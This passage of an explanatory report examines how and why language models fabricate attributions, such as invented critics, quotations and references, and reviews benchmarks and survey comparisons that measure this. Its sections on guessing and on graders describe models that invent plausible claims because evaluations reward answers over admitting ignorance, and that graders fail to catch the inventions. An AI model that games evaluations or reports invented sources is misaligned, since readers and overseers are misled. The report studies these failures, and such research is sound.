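Models may learn these habits from human writing. News stories are full of attributions, and encyclopedias report what scholars and critics think, so a model that predicts likely text will produce many attributions too. The training text also tends to leave out the reporting behind an attribution. Newspaper readers see "critics have accused the mayor" but not the three letters and two phone calls that led a reporter to write it. A model can therefore learn when such sentences usually appear without learning what a writer must find out before writing them.

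The articles in Russell and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation, since a headline and a publication's name were enough to get quotations. But the experiment wasn't designed to test it. Researchers could do that by training otherwise identical models on data with and without news, then comparing how often they invent sources.

WikiProject AI Cleanup offers the related explanation that models replace rare, specific facts with common, general ones. On this account, models would tend to turn "the Harbour Street tenants' group objected to the March permit" into "some critics have raised concerns". This is the editors' interpretation of what they have seen, not an experimental result. It would explain vague attributions better than invented quotations, which are very specific.

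Simple imitation also doesn't easily explain why heavy AI users would cite experts more often than people writing the same essay without help. The model may have been imitating journalism instead of personal essays, or later training may have changed its style.

### Questions that take a controversy for granted

Users can also prompt a fabrication unknowingly. The question "What are the controversies about Ilse Varden?" implies that there are some. If there are none, the question contains a *false presupposition*, which is an untrue assumption built into its wording. An honest answer would have to challenge that assumption, for example by saying that the model knows of no controversies. Any answer that lists controversies as requested will contain at least one invented accusation.

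Objecting to a question's false premise is probably harder for a model than it sounds. People mostly ask about someone's controversies when that person has had some, so in human writing a list of controversies usually follows the question. A model that has learned this pattern will give a list a higher probability than an objection, even for a mayor it has no information about. The same problem arises when a user asks for a biography with a "Criticism" section, or asks how the media reacted to a speech that got no coverage.

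Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example of models filling a gap in this way in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT described "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, and Claude wrote that the letters "most commonly" stand for an investment fund. Both chatbots made claims about how other people use the abbreviation, although they weren't asked which meaning was most common.

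That question shows how a request for an answer can lead a model to make up a consensus, though its presupposition wasn't necessarily false, since the letters may well stand for something. The next section covers controlled tests that measure how often models accept false presuppositions in questions. A request for an answer can't explain why models bring up critics when nobody asked about criticism.

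### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues have developed the most detailed argument about why models guess. It starts with pre-training, and holds even if the training data contains no errors:

1. Take all the plausible texts that a model could write and divide them into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$.
2. Make a quiz that consists half of valid texts and half of randomly chosen errors, where the task is to say which are valid.
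3. Use the model to take this quiz. Count its answer as "valid" whenever it gives a text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors.
4. If the model often gets the quiz wrong, it must also produce errors when it writes, because it gives too much probability to errors or too little to valid texts.

The exact result is

$$\text{error rate when writing} \ge 2 \times \text{error rate on the quiz} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

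Here $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training data at the quiz's cut-off. Pre-training tends to make it small.

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognise a misspelled word it has never seen. But no pattern connects people's names to their birthdays, so a model can't work out a birthday that was missing from its training data. To estimate how many such facts are missing, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once indicates how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

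What someone said on a given day is often this kind of fact. Kalai and colleagues mention town meeting notes as a likely source of facts that appear only once. If Councillor Reyes criticised the mayor in March and only one web page recorded it, the model has little chance of learning his words, and many other remarks would sound just as plausible.

The argument is much weaker for vague attributions than for invented quotations. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. But many endings to "critics have accused the mayor of" may be true. If there are as many true endings as false ones, $|V|/|E|$ equals 1. The error rate on the quiz can't be much more than one half, so the right-hand side of the formula is about zero or below, and the result guarantees nothing.

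It also counts only false statements as errors, so a made-up claim that Varden has critics counts as valid if it happens to be true. The actual rate of fabricated attributions could therefore be higher than the bound suggests.

References to books and articles don't fit the birthday pattern well either. Publications usually appear in many places, such as authors' web pages and other papers' reference lists, so few should be one-off facts. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They also say that follow-up experiments largely confirm the predicted link between one-off facts and hallucination, though these experiments didn't specifically test claims about people's views.

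### Why later training doesn't stop the guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so even a 1% chance is better than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, the average becomes $p - L(1-p)$, and guessing pays only when

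$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Results from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much the scoring matters. The last column is a calculation from the published percentages:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
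| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini by the usual measure, even though more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers are wrong. Deducting a point for each error puts GPT-5-mini far ahead. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave essentially no credit for admitting ignorance.

They also tried a simple way to reduce errors on four newer models. Each model answered twice, compared its answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. This reduced errors for all four models but also lowered the number of correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the method. When the questions included a stated one-point penalty for errors, the same method raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

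These experiments are strong evidence that common tests reward guessing, but they don't show that the tests cause models to invent critics. SimpleQA questions have one short answer, such as the years someone held office, whereas "what do people think of the mayor?" has no set answer that a program could check a response against. The tests would contribute to invented critics if models learned to guess on the first kind of question and carried that habit over to the second, which is plausible but still a conjecture.

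The exam analogy also predicts the wrong style of fabrication in some cases. Kalai and colleagues point out that a student who bluffs about a date writes "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn", because only an exact date can earn the point. This could explain an invented quotation with a name and date, but it doesn't explain a vague claim like "some observers have expressed concern".

### Graders who can't catch an invented critic

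Vague inventions are easier to explain if the grader can't check everything in a long answer. WildBench, the one test of the ten that gives some credit for expressing uncertainty, uses language models to grade replies to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations or missing information. "I don't know of any criticism of Varden" could therefore score lower than a full answer with invented critics, even if the grader noticed the invention.

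A model grader often won't notice that a critic mentioned in an answer is invented. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that model graders sometimes accept long, incorrect answers even in mathematics, where there is a right answer to compare with. An invented critic is harder to catch than a mathematical error, because a grader that searches and finds nothing still can't be sure that the critic doesn't exist.

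Suppose an answer earns an extra point for mentioning criticism, because it looks more complete, but loses three points overall if the grader discovers that the critics are invented. Inventing critics then raises the average score as long as the grader catches fewer than one in four inventions. A specific name gives the grader something to look up, so the vaguest inventions would be the least likely to be caught. This would explain why a model might write "critics" rather than "Councillor Reyes".

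Human graders may also prefer this style for its own sake. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes an experiment in which Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University recreated the stage of training where people choose the better of two answers. Participants preferred text containing words that chatbots overuse. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on people's approval could similarly favour whatever sounds convincing to most readers, including statistics and logical argument. Appeals to experts could spread in the same way, though Juzek and Ward tested vocabulary rather than attributions.

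An experiment could test this by showing graders pairs of answers that are identical except that one includes an invented sentence about critics. If graders preferred the version with the sentence, training on their choices would encourage fabrication. In the earlier example of 1,000 attributed claims, graders told to reject every attribution they can't confirm would reject 280 real claims along with the 300 invented ones. A model trained on those choices would learn to leave out genuine criticism that is hard to find.

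## Controlled tests with a known answer

Graders miss invented critics because they have no complete record to check an answer against. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking only questions whose answers they know, such as who wrote a published quotation or how many of eight reviews make the same complaint. The model answers from memory in some of these tests and from documents the researchers supply in others.

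### Naming the author of a quotation

*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models could identify who short quotations came from. Its benchmark, AttriBench, has two datasets, and the figures below come from the one with 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, divided equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Models recognise famous authors more easily, so the researchers matched authors across the four groups by the number of Google results for their names. The models had no web search, and the researchers switched off reasoning (the working-out many models do before answering) in every model that allowed it.

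Each model saw each quotation with two prompts. The direct prompt asked who wrote it, while the indirect prompt asked for a brief summary of the context in which it was written, so the model could choose whether to name an author. With the direct prompt, the strongest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, named the right author for roughly 25 to 27% of the quotations, and at least six of the 11 models did so for less than 10%.

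The other answers were of two kinds. Some named the wrong person, which is a misattribution, and some named nobody, which may be an honest admission of ignorance. Berman and colleagues also published how often each model named nobody, so the share of wrong names can be calculated for the two models whose accuracy they give under both prompts:

| Model and prompt | Right author | Wrong name | No name | Right when it named someone |
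|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, direct | 26.7% | 60.3% | 13.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1, indirect | 13.0% | 29.2% | 57.8% | 31% |
| Kimi-K2.5, direct | 22.5% | 66.5% | 11.0% | 25% |
| Kimi-K2.5, indirect | 16.4% | 49.2% | 34.4% | 25% |

Under the indirect prompt, which didn't ask for a name, both models named people less often, but the names they gave were wrong just as often (last column). If they had volunteered a name only when they were fairly sure of it, those names should have been right more often. GPT-5.1 gave a wrong name for 29% of the quotations under this prompt.

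Some of those wrong names may not be misattributions. The researchers' software looked for anything resembling an author's name, so it could have picked up someone the model mentioned for another reason, such as the subject of a speech. Another model checked 1,000 of the software's decisions and agreed with 99% of them, but that sample covered all kinds of answers, not just those with wrong names.

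The quotations were also harder than the ones people usually ask about. Accuracy rose steadily with an author's fame, and the strongest models were about 10 percentage points more accurate on quotations from white men than on those from any other group, even though the groups were equally famous by the researchers' measure. Accuracy should be higher than these averages when someone asks about a well-known line by a well-known writer, especially if the model can search.

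Berman and colleagues mainly studied missing names. Under the indirect prompt, models left out the author less often for white men than for anyone else, by an average of 15 percentage points compared with Black women. The researchers then repeated the test with five quotations and their authors added to the prompt, including the quotation in question. The models were almost always right when asked directly, but when asked only about the context, GPT-5.1 still failed to give the right author for about 4% of the quotations, and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B for about 20%. These failures include wrong names as well as missing ones. A missing name isn't a false statement, and the prompt hadn't required a name. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the researchers added "mentioning the author if relevant", so the models could credit the authors but didn't always do so without being asked.

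### Invented references and impossible meetings

Researchers can also ask a model about something they know doesn't exist. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models this way, the best of which were GPT-4 and others of its generation. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but the test designs are still useful.

In one task, Ravichander and colleagues asked models for scientific references supporting 1,780 false or misleading claims, such as that chloroquine can cure coronavirus. A good response would be to decline. GPT-4 supplied references for 48% of the prompts, and on average 33% of the references in an answer had titles that weren't in Semantic Scholar, a large index of research papers. GPT-3.5 supplied references for 67% of the prompts, and on average 62% of those in an answer were missing from the index. The researchers checked only whether each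 title existed. A real paper counted as correct even if its authors had never supported the claim, so the share of false attributions was probably higher than these figures.

In another task, the researchers asked about the "famous meeting" between two historical figures whose lives didn't overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and the engineer James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. GPT-4 never accepted the premise that they had met, whereas Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, did so 68% of the time. Another model graded the answers and agreed with human judgements in only 83% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

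Ravichander and colleagues then looked for the source of the invented meetings. They took 100 of these answers from each of three models and searched large collections of training text for documents that mentioned both people. Such documents were rare, so the models probably weren't repeating an existing story. This is one of the few direct signs that models fabricate events rather than copying other people's mistakes. It isn't conclusive, because companies rarely publish their training data and the researchers had to search a public substitute for two of the three models.

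HALoGEN also has a task called "false presuppositions", but its prompts are requests for lists, such as two continents whose names contain the letter "v". GPT-4 gave a list for 39% of these prompts, which may reflect how badly language models of that period handled spelling and counting. That rate is weak evidence of whether GPT-4 would have made up a scandal.

### Newer tests with invented people and events

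*The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) comes closer to the problem of invented critics. Its traps include experts who don't exist, such as a "Professor Eleanor Vance" of a Zurich institute, and events that never happened, such as the "1887 Copenhagen Accords". GPT-5.1 wrote the traps, and the researchers searched Google Scholar to confirm that they matched nothing real. Any account of a made-up professor's views is a fabrication, so the researchers don't have to prove that nobody said something. But they didn't grade the traps by difficulty, so a model might do well only because the names are implausible.

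Other tests use questions with false premises. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) combines four collections of such questions. Software generated one collection by swapping names in a database, which produced questions like "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" Another, CREPE, contains real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Of the 8,442 CREPE questions used in the paper, 2,200 (26%) contain a false premise. These premises are usually much less obviously false than the one about Anne Frank, and people evidently include them without noticing.

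The paper found that weak checking of presuppositions makes models worse at answering questions in general. A model that doubts too many premises will "correct" people who were right. When asked about politicians, it would deny real scandals, which could mislead readers as badly as inventing false ones. A fair test therefore needs to include both real and invented controversies and count both kinds of error.

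None of these collections covers what critics or the media have said. In *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) describe a method that could help build one that does. An expert fills in a form describing who will use the chatbot, what the test should measure and how the questions should vary, and a model then writes the questions. They tried this with school social workers, but an expert on political news could use the same form to produce questions about real and invented controversies.

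### Answers from 300 documents about TikTok

Fabrication is much easier to establish with a closed set of documents. Hagar and colleagues tested three AI tools on a set of 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. In July and August 2025, they asked each tool five questions, ranging from the main arguments for banning TikTok to details of particular court cases. They repeated the questions with 10, 100 and 300 documents where the tool allowed it.

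Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. Hagar and colleagues say that several hallucinations involved fabricated quotations and that attribution loss occurred in all three tools, but they don't give a count for either. In one of the errors they rated most serious, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as American lawmakers' response in kind to Chinese policy, a motive that doesn't appear in the document it cited.

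The paper is inconsistent about how many answers each tool gave. According to the methods section, ChatGPT couldn't take 300 documents and so gave only 10 answers, which would leave 15 each for Gemini and NotebookLM. The results section has 6 bad answers out of 15 for ChatGPT, 4 out of 10 for Gemini and 2 out of 15 for NotebookLM. The simplest explanation is that someone swapped the labels for ChatGPT and Gemini. The paper's other numbers support this. It says that bad answers contained an average of 4 hallucinations for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT, and that 5 hallucinations, or 14% of the total, belonged to the most serious category. If Gemini had 6 bad answers and ChatGPT had 4, the total is

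$$6 \times 4 + 2 \times 3 + 4 \times 1.5 = 36$$

and 5 out of 36 is 14%. With the labels as printed, the total is 31 and the share would be 16%. Fortunately, the swap doesn't affect the main result, since 6 out of 15 and 4 out of 10 are both 40%.

NotebookLM's rate was much lower, at 13% compared with 40%, but the numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. If all three tools were equally prone to error, NotebookLM would still have had two or fewer of the 12 bad answers about 7% of the time. It is plausible, though, that a tool built around citations would do better.

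A single researcher judged all the answers. This matters more for attribution loss than for fabricated quotations. Anyone can check whether a quotation appears in the documents, but people may disagree about whether a sentence still makes clear whose opinion it is. In NewsBench, even experienced fact-checkers agreed poorly about which claims were false. Without a second annotator, nobody knows how many of these 12 answers another reader would have accepted.

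### Accurate quotations that don't support the claim

Fabricated quotations should be the easiest attribution error to eliminate when a model is given the source, since it only needs to copy the text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how well 14 models quote medical guidelines. They gave each model 222 questions and relevant sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told it to support every clinical claim with a short verbatim quotation.

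The researchers checked the answers in stages. A program first looked for each quotation in the section that the model had cited, allowing for small differences in formatting and for an ellipsis in the middle. A judge model then saw the question, the claim and its quotations, and decided whether the quotations supported everything in the claim. Finally, for claims with only partial support because they included extra details, the judge looked for the missing evidence in the sections that the model had read. Results for five of the models show how different these measures are:

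| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims that the quotations fully supported | Claims supported after the further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The larger models almost always copy quotations accurately. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the program's check. Smaller models were far less reliable, and 31% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations failed. Some of these failures may be accurate quotations credited to the wrong section, because the program looked only in the section the model cited.

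The low figures for full support mostly reflect missing details. One of Claude Opus 5's answers included the claim that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy. The passage it quoted recommended telling patients about low-dose aspirin but didn't include the 12th week. Zhang and colleagues found that such details were usually somewhere in the sections the model had read, so these are poor citations rather than inventions. This is also why the figures in the last column are so much higher.

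In a smaller group of errors, the model stated a recommendation more strongly than the guideline text it quoted, for example by writing "must" where the guideline has "should". The judge found this in 40 of the 645 claims that Claude Opus 5 backed with a verbatim quotation. A program that compares only the words inside the quotation marks can't detect these errors. Readers may miss them too, because an exact quotation from a respected source makes the sentence next to it look reliable.

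The judge model seems to have been reasonably accurate. Two people each labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other, although both had co-written the paper. The task was also easy because the researchers had generated every question from a passage in the guidelines, so there was always something relevant to quote. A model might behave worse if it had to report that the guidelines don't address a question.

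### Counting how many people hold a view

Documents also make it possible to check words like "most" and "many". Suppose that eight residents of Port Ellery send the council comments on a plan to build flats above shops on Harbour Street, and a model summarises them in four sentences. Someone can read the comments and count:

| Sentence in the summary | Comments expressing this view | Assessment |
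|---|---|---|
| Most residents objected to the building's height. | 3 of 8 | "Most" is wrong |
| Many welcomed the new shops. | 5 of 8 | Accurate |
| Some were worried about parking. | 2 of 8 | Accurate |
| Others felt that the mayor had favoured the developer. | 0 of 8 | Fabricated |

There are only eight comments, so the zero in the last row is conclusive. Pointing out that most mayors have critics would not justify the sentence.

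The first row needs more care. If one of the other comments praises the height and the remaining four don't mention it, then three of the four people who discussed the height objected to it, and "most of those who mentioned the height objected" would be accurate. The word "residents" is also a problem, because the eight people who chose to write in may not be typical of the town. Even if all eight had objected, only a survey could show what most residents thought.

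Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, automated this kind of counting for summaries of Amazon reviews. Some earlier evaluations had treated a sentence as faithful if a single review supported it, and by that standard, one complaint about the height would be enough to justify the first row. Malon's score instead depends on how many reviews support each sentence. For $m$ reviews and a summary of $n$ sentences, it is

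$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{m \times n}$$

where $s_1$ is the number of reviews that imply the first sentence, $s_2$ the number that imply the second, and so on. To stop a summary from scoring well by stating the obvious or repeating itself, Malon counts a sentence as 0 if it follows from the mere fact that someone bought the product, or if an earlier sentence already implies it.

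Malon tested this on 32 products with eight reviews each. Summaries written by people scored between 0.22 and 0.24, meaning that fewer than two of the eight reviews supported a typical sentence. Sentences picked at random from the reviews did nearly as well, at 0.18 to 0.19. The summarising programs of the time, which were much weaker than current language models, scored between 0.18 and 0.20. A procedure that picked the most widely supported sentences reached 0.47. People are evidently not very good at choosing the most common opinions, even from eight short reviews, so a human-written summary is a poor standard for judging a model's.

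The Harbour Street summary would score $(3 + 5 + 2 + 0)/32$, or 0.31. That is higher than the human-written summaries, despite the false majority and the invented complaint. (The comparison is loose, since people may agree more about a building than about a pair of shoes.) This happens because the score rewards a summary for including common opinions and ignores any claims about how common they are. Anyone applying the method has to remove "most" before counting, because no single comment can imply a claim about most residents. A summary that included the accurate statement "one resident mentioned the drains" would lose points for including a rare view.

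Testing a claim about prevalence means comparing its quantity word with the count. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) partly does this with a rubric that grades summaries of reviews on how common they imply an opinion to be, whether they clearly express disagreements, and whether they contain opinions that no review supports. The last criterion would catch the complaint about the mayor. But the scores run from zero to ten, and are less informative than a count of false majorities and invented opinions would be.

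For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI will change people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. When AI models summarized the opinions, every model represented participants who thought they were in the minority less well than it represented the others.

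This makes it plausible that models exaggerate agreement, since a summary that omits dissent looks more unanimous than the comments were. But omitting a minority view is different from claiming that a majority exists, and the comparison measured only how well the summaries conveyed people's opinions. Some people who thought they were in the minority may also have been wrong.

### When a belief is false

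A model can also deny a real belief. If a resident writes that the new flats will be 20 storeys high when the plans show six, a faithful summary should still report that belief. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) used KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact, to test whether models can separate what someone believes from what is true. Some questions took the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, whether or not X is true. When X was false, the models confirmed the belief only 54.4% of the time, compared with about 80.7% when the belief belonged to someone else, such as "Mary".

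The published version of the study covers 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about the study, divides them into those released before GPT-4o (May 2024) and those released from GPT-4o onwards. The older models were 15.5% less accurate about a third person's beliefs when those beliefs were false, while the newer models were only 1.6% less accurate. But the newer models were still 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's own belief when it was false than when it was true, and tended to correct the user instead.

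Summaries and news reports are mostly about third parties, so the 1.6% figure is more relevant here. It is encouraging, at least for sentences this simple. The first-person result matters when users are the source, such as when someone asks a chatbot to write up their own notes.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) investigated why models get the first-person questions wrong. They gave ten open-weight models the same statements with 18 other expressions in place of "believe". With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember" and reversed with "seriously doubt", where accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements. The gap was also large for the group of expressions about where a belief came from, which includes "was told" and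 "read online". So models may be reluctant to accept that a user was told something false, as well as that the user believes it.

Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to the models answering a different question, whether the statement is true. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of the responses consisted mainly of fact-checking. When the statement was false, these responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. The gap could have come from which questions prompted fact-checking, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. For "believe" and three similar expressions, telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false statements from 48% to 81%, and telling them to check lowered it to 37%. This is good evidence that most of the errors come from confusion about the task, and that the models can do better.

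Each KaBLE question states the belief and the model only has to acknowledge it, so KaBLE doesn't test fabrication. But the same confusion could, in principle, produce invented agreement. A model that treats "do experts believe X?" as "is X true?" might say that most experts believe X whenever it would answer that X is true, even with no information about any expert's view. Researchers could test this by giving a model several statements from Mary, none of them about X, and asking whether she believes X. The correct answer would be that there's no way to know. If models said yes more often when X was true, they would be inferring people's beliefs from the facts.

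### From test scores to everyday answers

How often ordinary answers contain a fabricated attribution depends on what people ask, so these percentages don't measure it. Suppose a model invents accusations in 30% of its answers to questions about controversies that never happened. If a quarter of users' questions about politicians presuppose such a controversy, roughly the rate of false presuppositions in CREPE, then 7.5% of answers to questions about politicians would contain an invented accusation. If only one question in a hundred does, the figure would be 0.3%. The tests measure the 30%, but provide almost no information about how often users ask such questions.

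The conditions in these tests can make errors more or less likely than in ordinary use. AttriBench makes them more likely because it uses obscure quotations and allows no search and almost no reasoning. Zhang and colleagues made them less likely by giving the models the right guidelines and explicit instructions to quote them, which few users do. GPT-4 refused to describe any of the impossible meetings, while smaller models from the same period described hundreds, so a result for one model doesn't show how chatbots in general behave.

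The bigger limitation is that these tests only work on claims definite enough to have a known answer. They suit named authors, paper titles and exact quotations better than the vague "critics" and "observers" a model may mention in passing. Of the tests above, only those based on supplied documents can detect a made-up unnamed critic, and they do so by ruling out everything the model might have learned elsewhere.

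Researchers could run a similar test of what models write from memory by asking about an invented person. They could request a short profile of Ilse Varden, mayor of Port Ellery, without mentioning criticism, and count how many answers include critics. Any critic mentioned, however vaguely, would be fabricated. The test would likely miss some fabrication, because a good model would answer that it has no information about Varden but might still add unnamed critics to a profile of a real mayor about whom it has little information.

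## Models' claims about public opinion compared with surveys

Claims about what "most people" think are often too vague to check, but surveys can settle some of them. A survey has a defined population, so it's clear who counts as "people", and it puts the same question to everyone. If the researchers chose respondents at random, they can also calculate how far the result is likely to be from the figure for the whole population. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes a survey of 5,166 US adults in August 2026 with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. Pew reports that 83% of those asked remembered exactly where they were or what they were doing when they heard about the 11 September attacks. A model would be right to write that most of them remember, but "nearly all" would be an exaggeration.

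The margin of error covers only chance differences in who ends up in the sample. The response rate for Pew's survey was 3%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it as nonrespondents, and people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. In *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, Keeter (2026) found that polls before the November 2026 US elections got the direction right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage.

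Some polls are also fake. In October 2026 the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating survey data. *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that the firm's polls had appeared in AI platforms' answers about 15 election races. A chatbot that repeats such a poll has no real evidence about voters, even though it didn't invent the source.

### Answering as a voter and estimating what voters think

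Researchers have tested models on two tasks that are easy to confuse, which *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls *emulation* and *estimation*. In emulation, a model answers a survey question as if it were, say, a Republican over 65, and the researchers add up many such answers. In estimation, the model states what share of Republicans over 65 would choose each answer.

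A model makes a claim about public opinion only when it estimates how many people hold a view. A model playing a voter who wants lower taxes gives no such estimate. But anyone who adds up these role-played answers and reports the total as public opinion is making such a claim.

Early studies focused on whether models could emulate survey respondents. In 2023 Argyle and colleagues proposed "silicon samples", in which a model answers as a series of people whose characteristics the researchers describe. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with American surveys and found that models with only pre-training matched people's answers better than models with post-training. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's simulated answers to a US election survey looked realistic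 on average. But using them to analyze how opinions varied with age, race and other characteristics would often have led to different conclusions than using the human data.

Simulated respondents also agree with each other too much. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared them with people in the World Values Survey and found that their answers varied less on every question, with only about 24% of the human variance overall. Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concluded that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The same researchers report in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

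A chatbot may be more accurate than these results if someone asks it directly what share of people hold a view. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) had GPT-4o-mini both simulate individual respondents and estimate a group's answers directly. They used 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans, whom they divided into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. The model's direct estimate of the average answer was closer to the survey result than the simulated average in 73% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. On average, its error was smaller by about 10% of the answer scale. The direct estimates were slightly too varied, while the simulated individuals' answers were far too uniform, with an average error in spread ten times as large.

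Post-training may widen the gap between how well models estimate a group's opinions and how well they emulate its members. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested three open-weight models with and without post-training on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. When emulating group members, the models without post-training shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained versions roughly doubled them. Post-training generally improved the models' estimates of group opinion. Chatbots are post-trained, so they are probably better at stating what a group thinks than at impersonating its members.

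### How far off the estimates are

The most recent large test of estimation is *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They asked 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, to estimate, without searching the web, what percentage of people chose each answer in real surveys. Of the questions, 961 came from older surveys, whose results the models may have seen in training, and 250 came from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after the models were trained.

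Bang and colleagues measure accuracy in respondents. A model worth $r$ respondents is as accurate, on average, as a poll of $r$ people chosen at random. If a share $p$ of the population would answer yes to a question, a poll of that size is typically off by

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r}}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to a question that splits people 60 to 40.

| Model | Worth on older surveys | Worth on new polls | Typical error of a poll as accurate as the model was on new polls |
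|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 respondents | 49 respondents | 7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 35 | 8 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 | 32 | 9 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10 | 14 | 13 points |
| OLMo-3-7B | 6 | 7 | 19 points |

Even the best model was therefore only as accurate as a very small poll. It still did much better than dividing the public equally among the answers, which was about as accurate as polling 4 people for the older surveys and 5 for the new polls. Most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better, so the higher scores on new polls don't mean that models predict new opinions better than old ones.

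Accuracy varied widely between questions. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were on average as accurate as polling 23 people, and they were about that accurate or better on three-quarters of the older questions, but the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of its squared error. Its estimates were only as accurate as polling 17 people on surveys in Africa and Latin America, compared with 345 people on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely cited American survey whose results it may have memorised.

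Other tests also found uneven accuracy:

- Grief-Albert and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as a reference for estimation. It put about 14% of respondents under the wrong answer on average, compared with 27% for an equal split.
- *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) treated the probability a model gave to each answer as an estimate of the share of people who would choose it. On six selected questions, the errors ranged from 1.9 to 23.5 points. For women with traditional values, the estimate on one workplace question was 19.7% when the survey found 62.4%.
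- Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points across 14 races, while polling averages missed it by 6.4. An error in the margin is twice the error in either party's share, so these are errors of about 4 and 3 points in the share. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result.

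Asking a second chatbot is a poor way to check the first. In Bang and colleagues' test, the two best models' estimates were, in squared distance, almost three times closer to each other than to the truth. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Combining all 16 models raised the best score on the older surveys from 23 respondents to only 25.

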